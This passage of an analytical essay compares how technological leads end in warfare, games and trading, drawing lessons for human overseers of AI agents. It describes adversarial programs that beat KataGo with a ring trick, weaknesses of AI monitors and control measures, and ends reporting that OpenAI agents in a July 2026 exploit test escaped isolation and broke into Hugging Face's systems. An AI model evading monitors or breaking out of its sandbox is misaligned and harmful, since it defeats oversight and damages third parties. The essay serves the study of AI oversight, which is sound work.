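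| British radar system | July 1940 | Summer 1940, but Germany misread it | 1941 | 1941 | 4 to 9 months | Germany built its own system, and the attacks moved elsewhere |
| Atomic monopoly | August 1945 | August 1945, earlier for Soviet spies | August 1949 | August 1949 | 4 years | The Soviet Union copied it, with help from spies |
| Stealth | 1984 or 1989 | 1991 | 1999 | 2002, for strong rivals | 13 to 18 years | China and Russia countered it |

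Apart from stealth, these advantages lasted four years or less. The table probably makes the world look more orderly than it was. Moving the end of the armoured advantage from Kursk to Stalingrad would shorten it by eight months, and measuring Britain's naval advantage by the number of ships instead of their design would extend it to 1918.

### Two theories of how leads spread

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains these differences by what an innovation demands of those who want to adopt it. They need money, which he calls financial intensity, and they need to be able to change how they recruit, train and fight, which he calls organisational capital. The more an innovation requires of either, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer states try to adopt it. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* gives his ratings for several innovations:

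| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | Very high | Very high |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Modest |
| Modern surface fleets | Medium | Medium |
| Suicide terrorism | Very low | Very high |

Countries that are already strong tend to benefit from expensive innovations and face more danger from cheap ones. The first country to master an innovation keeps its lead longest if others must reorganise to copy it. This fits the long American lead in aircraft carriers and the short one in atomic bombs, which the Soviet Union could build without first redesigning its army.

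A power that invents a technology can also have trouble reorganising around it. Between 1850 and 1880, according to Larsen, the French navy was the first to develop shell guns and to deploy a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship. Internal disagreements prevented it from building a strategy around any of these inventions, so it never overtook the British.

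Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. This contradicts many scholars' assumption that latecomers can catch up cheaply by using other countries' research. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Dreadnought, whereas China has struggled to build fighters that rival American ones. Stolen plans are of limited use because much of the difficulty is getting thousands of parts to work together. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gilli brothers add that a tiny imperfection can make an aircraft fail or expose it to the enemy's defences.

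The dates are consistent with this. The German navy took about three years to field a battleship comparable to Dreadnought. China took roughly 15 years to bring its stealth fighter into service, from the start of work in the early 2000s to 2017. The American F-22, which the Gillis consider superior, had entered service in 2005.

Farley wrote in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) that the Gillis' claim of a growing advantage for whoever moves first would have enormous implications if it was right, but he raised several objections. Dreadnought combined parts that already existed, while stealth required new research, so the Gillis may be comparing an easy case from 1906 with a hard one from today. He thinks precision-guided weapons are the better modern equivalent of Dreadnought, and China seems to have mastered those more effectively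 than stealth. Countries can also buy weapons or produce them jointly with an ally, and some could build missiles or nuclear weapons but choose not to. Farley still accepts that the argument is strong for the most advanced systems.

The two theories are partly compatible. Complexity makes an innovation more expensive and harder to organise, so Horowitz would also expect stealth to spread slowly. They differ more over the general trend, since the Gillis see complexity rising across modern weapons, while Horowitz's theory allows a new weapon to be cheap and simple.

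Both theories are mainly about copying, but a rival can end an advantage without copying it. According to Brow, China and Russia ended the general advantage of stealth through air defences and other measures well before either had a comparable aircraft in service. So even if the Gillis are entirely right about imitation, advantages may not have become more durable. For advantages to last longer, countermeasures would also have to become more difficult, and the Gillis' two cases do not show this.

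Horowitz later applied his theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He expected military AI to spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial software, and more slowly if it depended on specialised military research. The distinction is still useful, although commercial AI systems can be extremely expensive to develop.

### Drones in Ukraine and Iran

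Unlike stealth aircraft, drones are cheap and built mostly from commercial parts, and soldiers can modify them near the front. Both theories predict that a lead in drones will be short.

Turkish TB2 drones destroyed many Armenian vehicles in 2020 and many Russian ones in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia organised its air defences, and within months Ukraine had mostly stopped using TB2s for attacks near the front. Researchers from RUSI, a British defence institute, found that Ukraine's small quadcopters survived about three flights on average in 2022, and in May 2023 they estimated that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. These loss figures show how intense the contest was but not how quickly either side adapted.

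The decline of Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, has been measured better. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress that its success rate in Ukraine fell from 70% to 6% within six weeks as Russia adapted its jamming. Confidential Ukrainian assessments reported by the Washington Post describe a similar fall, to below 10%, but over months. Even the slower decline is much faster than anything in Brow's thesis.

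In 2024 Russian units began to get around jamming by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable and need no radio signal. Ukrainian units had similar drones within about a year. Mark Milley, formerly the most senior American general, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) that each country was racing to develop technologies to overcome the other's defences.

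Similar short cycles occurred in the First World War. In mid-1915 Germany introduced a fighter that could fire a machine gun forward through its propeller. By the following spring, the British and French had largely ended this advantage with aircraft that did not need to fire through the propeller, for instance because it was at the back. Enemies who fight every day see each new weapon almost immediately, can examine the wreckage and have an urgent reason to respond. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, flew in secret for years and then saw combat only occasionally, against countries that could do little about them. Part of the difference in how long these leads lasted may therefore come from whether the rivals were at war, rather than from how complex the technology was.

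How long a lead lasts also depends on what one counts. A particular radio frequency may work for a few weeks, but drones have made it dangerous to move near the front for years, and neither side has found a general defense against them. An army that reliably adapts a little faster than its enemy could keep an advantage for the whole war, even if none of its individual methods lasts.

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026), Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, argues that the United States is losing the technological dominance it has long relied on. It once held major leads in stealth and precision weapons, he writes, but will get no such lead in drones and AI. His main example is the war with Iran between 28 February and 8 April. American forces controlled the sky and carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran still launched over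 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, about 170 a day, and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. When Scharre wrote, Iran's government was still in power and still controlled shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

The war is better evidence about the limits of military power than about how technological leads end. Iran did not match American aircraft or find a way to stop them, and seven American service members died in 39 days of fighting. But Iran had enough cheap weapons to keep hitting back, so American air superiority was not enough to get the United States what it wanted. France had a similar experience in Algeria, where its opponents had no drones. Scharre's prediction about drones and AI is more plausible than his example, because it fits Horowitz's theory about cheap commercial technology.

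Others think the United States has a different problem. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) argues that the American military still has its technological edge but is losing the ability to field it "at scale, at speed, and under constant pressure". *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, August 2026) describes the American gap in military AI as institutional, not technological, and argues that scarcity pushes adversaries towards choices that prove deadlier in battle than what Western procurement produces. If they are right, the United States could keep inventing the best weapons and still lose its advantage, much as the French navy did in the nineteenth century.

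## Contests between people and superhuman machines

No two wars happen under the same conditions, so it is hard to tell why one lead outlasted another. Games are closer to controlled experiments because players can repeat them thousands of times under the same rules. In several games, a machine has overtaken the best human players, and people have then looked for ways to beat it.

### The ring trick in Go

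In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Later programs are much stronger, and KataGo is the strongest program that anyone can download.

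Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried to beat KataGo by finding its blind spots instead of playing better Go. They trained another program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it.

The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. Once KataGo followed a simple rule about when to pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

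Wang and colleagues next trained an adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. It lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. Training this adversary would have taken about six years on one graphics processor, or 14% of the processor time used to train KataGo.

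"Visits" measure how much KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move. With 4,096 visits, it plays much better than any person, but the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against it. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is nevertheless a terrible Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a collection of game records from the project. So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best people in the world. The Elo formula puts all players on a single scale, so it cannot represent this cycle. An overseer who uses a very capable AI system as a monitor should therefore not assume that only a more capable agent could get past it.

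People could also use the trick themselves. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes him as a strong amateur. Without further help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on a popular Go server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone.

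Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero, a different program, which the adversary beat only 6% of the time. The settings may have differed, but a person who understood the idea seems able to adapt it to a new opponent much better than the program that discovered it. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so it apparently took a machine to find it.

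### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about one in 1,250 of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo using only 32 visits had beaten the original adversary in all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing the total computing power used to train it by about half. It won 47% of 400 games against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

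Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame. New attackers beat all of these programs often enough to make the defences unreliable:

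| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The "different trick" got KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then kept it from recapturing in time. All the other attackers in the table used some version of the ring, though people find these versions about equally easy to defend against.

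The defences helped somewhat, and so did having KataGo search more. The attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games won only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap.

In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. That would favour the defender if there were eventually no new attacks to find. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender hasn't fixed, and several of the successful attackers used between 5% and 26% as much computing power as went into the program they beat.

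Ancient armies had a similar problem with elephants. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) recounts that when Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the inhabitants covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at his elephants, which panicked and fled. Antigonus afterwards housed pigs among the elephants, which probably made them less vulnerable to this tactic.

The ring weakness had still not been fixed in May 2024, eighteen months after Wang and colleagues published it, even though the developers had known about it for well over a year, had many examples and were actively working on it. An overseer who discovers a flaw in an agent or a monitor should probably not expect one round of retraining to remove it.

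### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul by playing ordinary Go with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

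Shin spent months studying KataGo before the match. He told Seoul Shinmun that in practice he had never beaten it with a two-stone handicap, even when it had less time to think (*AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다*, 2026). KataGo always plays the move it calculates to be best and does not gamble when it is behind, so he decided to exploit its predictability. In the second game he followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves that players had learned from AI. The sequence settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*).

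The time rules also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game plus 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Few overseers work with an agent that, like KataGo in this match, has to pause while they think.

Three games are a small sample. Shin had put his chances of beating KataGo at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time, so he had probably underestimated himself. But he said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone head start, and he thinks that winning without one would be impossible even if all of humanity made it a goal.

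People have become better at Go since 2016. Chosun Online reports that the AlphaGo of that year would need a three-stone head start for an even game against today's KataGo. If head starts simply added up, anyone who could play KataGo evenly with two stones would be stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol. Park Jung-sang, a commentator and top-ranked professional, said that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult. People have copied part of the machine's advantage, but the machines have also improved, and the gap in even games has lasted ten years so far.

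### OpenAI Five and the teams that kept winning

OpenAI Five was a team of five bots that played the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In August 2018 the bots won two games against a team of strong players and lost a third, for which the audience had deliberately picked them a bad set of heroes (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month they lost two games to even better players (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). In April 2019 they beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0.

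A few days later, OpenAI let anybody play against the bots, partly to see whether creative players could beat them consistently. Between 18 and 21 April, the bots won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). This slightly overstates their success, because OpenAI counted every abandoned game as a win for the bots. People lost 459 games before any team won one, according to Player.One.

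The 42 human wins were spread very unevenly. One team won ten, and three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). OpenAI counted 29 winning teams and Player.One 22. The lower number fits these streaks better, because they leave only 23 wins for all the other teams. The team with ten wins used the same strategy throughout, which ONE Esports identifies as split-pushing, or attacking different parts of the map at once instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. Early in their training, the bots had focused too much on big fights and had fallen behind when opponents avoided them, so some of that weakness may have remained.

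The winning teams needed only a few days of play to beat the bots, without being able to examine their code or train programs against them. People played the bots for an average of two and a half hours, though GamesBeat reports that one person played for nearly 30. The bots could not adapt because OpenAI had switched off their learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor that month, so nobody found out how quickly the strategy would have spread among players or whether more training would have defeated it.

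Some critics doubted that the Dota 2 bots won through better strategy. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) discusses the complaint that the bots, despite a reaction time of about 200 milliseconds, interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. One critic compared them to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". This is a fair objection to treating the game as a test of intelligence, but it matters less for supervision, because speed and coordination are a large part of AI agents' advantage over their overseers.

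### Racing drones

Drone racing involves physical risks that board games don't. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced their autonomous drone, Swift, against three champion pilots who had practised on the course for a week. Swift, which carried its own camera and computer, won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

No pilot found a way to beat Swift every time. Of Swift's ten defeats, four came from collisions with the other drone, two from hitting a gate, and four from the pilot being faster. Swift flew to minimize its expected time whether it was ahead or behind, while a pilot in the lead could slow down to avoid a crash. Shin noticed a similar pattern in KataGo, which does not take bigger risks when it is losing.

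In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of a professional racing league in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. In January 2026 the pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat another team's autonomous drone there over a series of races. The two events used different drones, courses and pilots, so their results do not form a trend. They do suggest that people and machines were still close enough in drone racing for either to win, which stopped being true in Go soon after 2016.

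### When more time helps people

A slower side can still win a contest if it makes better use of a long time limit. In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents (summarised in Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*).

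METR's human score for 32 hours is the best result from separate eight-hour attempts, so it partly reflects different people having different ideas. The agents divided their time into many shorter attempts. An overseer might get a wider range of ideas by asking four colleagues to look at a problem independently than by thinking about it for four times as long.

The agents in that test used models from 2024, so the 32-hour result is probably out of date. Margondai and colleagues observe that when AI systems have overtaken experts on a type of task, they have often gone from well below expert level to expert level in only one to two years. The nine Claude agents that outscored two human researchers in April 2026 worked for about 89 hours each, which suggests that agents no longer stall after a few hours. On tasks with a clear score, people probably now need a time limit well beyond 32 hours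 to overtake agents, if they still can at all. Finding out would require testing people and current agents on the same tasks.

Even in 2024, an overseer could have used this human strength only if the agent's actions could wait. An agent that makes a decision every 80 seconds makes 1,440 decisions in 32 hours. Careful thought may still help overseers decide what an agent is allowed to do, or investigate something that has already gone wrong, but they cannot use it to approve each action.

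### People and machines on the same team

After computers defeated people at chess, people began playing with computers as partners. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to grandmasters, chess programs and any combination of the two. They ran several programs at once and were good at deciding which to trust when the programs disagreed.

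The amateurs used inexpensive computers and programs that anyone could buy. Their method remained useful for perhaps ten years. In a 2014 tournament, teams of people and programs still won more games than programs playing alone, but by the end of the 2010s a person who overruled a good program usually made its play worse. In correspondence chess, where players may use any program, nearly all top-level games are now draws.

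This advantage ended when chess programs improved so much that people had little left to correct. The programs' developers did not have to study the teams' methods. KataGo also became stronger overall, but the ring trick still worked against it. General improvement seems to fix mistakes that occur in ordinary play better than those that occur only when an opponent provokes them.

Outside games, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In recognising fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and both together 69%.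 In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and both together 90%.

People seem to know when to overrule an AI mainly on tasks they do better than it does. Results were also worse when the task was to decide something than to create something, and supervision consists largely of decisions. However, Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments predate today's language models and often used simple classifiers. The results also varied far more between experiments than chance could explain, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

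An overseer's job also differs from the task in these experiments, which was to get as many answers right as possible. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 4% of an agent's good decisions may still be worth having if the same reviewer prevents one disaster a year, but to do that the reviewer must be able to recognise the disaster. Pelrine could beat a program far stronger than he was because he knew exactly which mistake to look for.

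Working with AI can also change how well people perform without it. After doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Margondai and colleagues treat this result cautiously because it comes from only 19 doctors and the patients in the two periods differed. They also describe AI as improving against a human baseline "that does not improve at all", but human Go players have improved. The results for doctors and Go players may differ partly because the doctors used AI to help with the work itself, while Shin uses it to study his mistakes and then plays without it.

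### Rematches and fixed rules

People who lose a game can usually try again. People lost to OpenAI Five 459 times before their first win, and none of those defeats made the next game harder. Atahualpa could not try again after his defeat at Cajamarca. If an agent's first success gave it lasting control of something important, a weakness that people discovered only after many attempts would be of little use.

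KataGo also can't respond to a defeat by changing the rules, recruiting help or making a copy of itself elsewhere. An agent with internet access has many more options, including some that nobody thought to forbid. Tseng and colleagues argue that if it is this hard to make a program reliable against attack in a game with few legal moves and clear rules, it will probably be harder in the open world.

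However, overseers can often set the conditions, as the organisers of Shin's match did when they gave him two stones and limited KataGo's time. A company can restrict an agent's access or make it wait for approval. It can also test a fixed copy of the agent many times before anyone relies on it, and train other programs to find its weaknesses. The results would be less useful if the agent could tell it was being tested and behaved differently, a problem Wang and colleagues never had with KataGo.

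## Deployed machines that outran their supervisors

Outside games, overseers may not get a second chance. There have been accidents in electronic trading, air defence and the testing of AI agents in which people had the authority to stop a machine but used it too late or not at all.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary in full. The trouble began with E-Minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

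| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, sell some of what they have just bought, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and add only about 200 to their holdings, while the price falls another 1.7% |
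| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price begins to recover |
| After 2:45 | Many firms' programs switch themselves off, and some shares trade at a cent or at $100,000 |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, trading volume rose and the program sold faster, even though there were hardly any new buyers. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

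The halt lasted five seconds, which is far too short for people to work out what is going on. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but the exchange completed no trades. That was enough for some buyers to return. So the measure that stopped the fall also worked at machine speed, under a rule people had written in advance.

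In the market for individual shares, stopping the machines made things worse. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a large price movement so that staff could investigate. The staff wondered whether the prices were errors or the result of some catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had grown almost tenfold. With so many buyers gone, some orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids of one cent. An overseer who switches off an agent that other people rely on could cause similar trouble, unless someone is ready to take over its work.

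According to the SEC, exchange officials agreed on a common standard for cancelling trades as the markets closed. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Sales at 55% below the 2:40 price were therefore not reversed.

People repaired much of the damage before they understood its causes. *What caused flash crash* (Mother Jones, October 2010) quoted the New York Times as saying that the official report had found no market manipulation behind the plunge. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, with manipulating the E-Mini market on the day of the crash and on other days. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

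### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, had a major trading failure on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to late July, when a technician installed new code on seven of the company's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. The eighth server still had an old function that could no longer detect when it had filled an order.

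Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, the eighth server started processing 212 customer orders and placed each one repeatedly. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up but could not tell where it came from. While the server kept trading, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then developed the same fault.

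Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it had made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, and it ultimately lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute. In the formula for harm before intervention, the detection lag after 9:30 was short and nearly all the damage happened during the response time, so a better alarm at 9:31 would have saved little. Knight could have prevented the entire loss by reading the emails in the 89 minutes before the market opened.

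Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected unexplained trades, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate in that account, they passed the limit in less than a second. The account also held other positions, so an automatic cut-off might have stopped orders on ordinary days too. Knight instead relied on people to watch a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

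A regulation already required brokers to have controls against this kind of accident, and Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012. The company had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally trading on test data, but its changes would prevent only that particular mistake. KataGo's developers had a similar difficulty when they trained it against one version of the ring trick and it then lost to another.

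The exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. Other firms rescued the company within days, and its parent merged with a competitor the following July.

### Racing for a millionth of a second

High-frequency traders compete mostly with one another. When the E-Mini, a stock-index future, rises in Chicago, a fund in New York that follows the same index should rise too, but for a moment some firms still offer it at the old price. Other firms race to buy it before the sellers can withdraw their offers. An exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so the first firm gets everything, even if the next message arrives a millionth of a second later.

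*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured how long such opportunities lasted between the E-Mini and one of these funds. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. Competition shortened the opportunities but hardly changed the profit from each one. The paper estimated the total profit available from this one pair at about $75 million a year. In 2010 a company opened a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, at a reported cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within about two years, microwave links were faster.

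Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, could also see the losers of these races because their data included failed messages. The data covered 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015 and contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The researchers found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about half the smallest step by which a price can change, but races made up about a fifth of all trading. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races were worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

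Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The data cover 43 days, which is too short a period to show how long any of them stayed ahead. But a lead of a few millionths of a second is easy to lose, and the history of cable and microwave links suggests that a firm could keep one for a couple of years at most.

A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long as a typical race between trading machines. Even in 2005, the median trading opportunity was over before a person could have pressed a key. Machines have therefore kept their lead over human traders in this kind of work for two decades. During that time, the firms that own the machines kept overtaking one another, and their leads ended when rivals copied them. Human traders have been able to match the machines' speed only by buying a machine.

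### Halts, speed bumps and batch auctions

Exchanges and regulators can change how much speed is worth, most simply by halting trading. According to the SEC, within weeks of the flash crash the exchanges proposed a five-minute pause in trading any S&P 500 share whose price moved too sharply. Unlike a five-second pause, this would give people time to think.

Trading halts have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, a similar rule triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Traders then found it harder to work out what a fund was worth, because some of the shares it held were not trading. In March 2020 the whole American stock market halted four times in ten days. It reopened in good order each time, but prices kept falling because the pandemic gave investors good reason to sell. Halts help catch mistakes but do little to stop a fall like that.

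A speed bump delays messages by a fixed or random amount. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During that delay, the exchange can update certain customers' orders to the latest price, which protects those customers from faster traders. When TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a delay of one to three thousandths of a second in 2015, it exempted some of the firms that were offering to trade. Chen, Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that the exempted firms gained while trading costs rose across the market. Who is delayed matters at least as much as the length of the delay. A company using AI agents would want to delay the agent's actions but not the overseer's cancellations.

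Budish, Cramton and Shim wanted to go further and replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry out all matching orders at a single price. A firm that is faster by an amount δ gains from it only if the news arrives in the last δ of an interval of length τ:

share of cases in which the lead matters = δ / τ

With a lead of 10 millionths of a second and an interval of a tenth of a second, the faster firm is the only one to get its order in on time in one case in 10,000. In all the others, both firms do, and the one that offers the better price wins.

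Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. The figure was calculated rather than measured in a trial, and it leaves out how traders might respond. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Exchanges that earn money by selling fast connections have little reason to switch from continuous trading to auctions.

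Even a full batch auction would not let people compete with machines, because a tenth of a second is still shorter than a human reaction time. These rules reduce one machine's advantage over another. People kept some control over the markets by other means, such as setting limits beforehand and cancelling trades afterwards.

### Patriot missiles over Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which are designed to shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two allied planes. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot who thought a Patriot radar was targeting him fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

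The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The system's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the plane's electronic identification, which had probably failed, did not respond to the system's query. The crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had little contact with their headquarters and could not see the wider air picture. Their training had covered typical threats but not how to recognise false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

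The crew had the authority to refuse, but almost all their information came from the machine they were supposed to check, and they thought they were about to be hit. Most people would probably have fired under those conditions.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how this precaution failed on 2 April. Crews saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. She had not ordered anyone to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The precaution depended on everyone knowing which mode the system was in.

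The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when there would be no time for anything else. In 2003, however, Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have made about four such mistakes. The board wanted better identification of friendly aircraft, better links between batteries and the rest of the air defences, and more operator involvement.

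It is hard to tell how much such changes helped, because the Iraqi missile threat and the heavy air traffic both ended within weeks. The inquiries show that a human decision added little protection when the person had only a minute to decide and one source of information.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can attack flawed software, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for it. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage.

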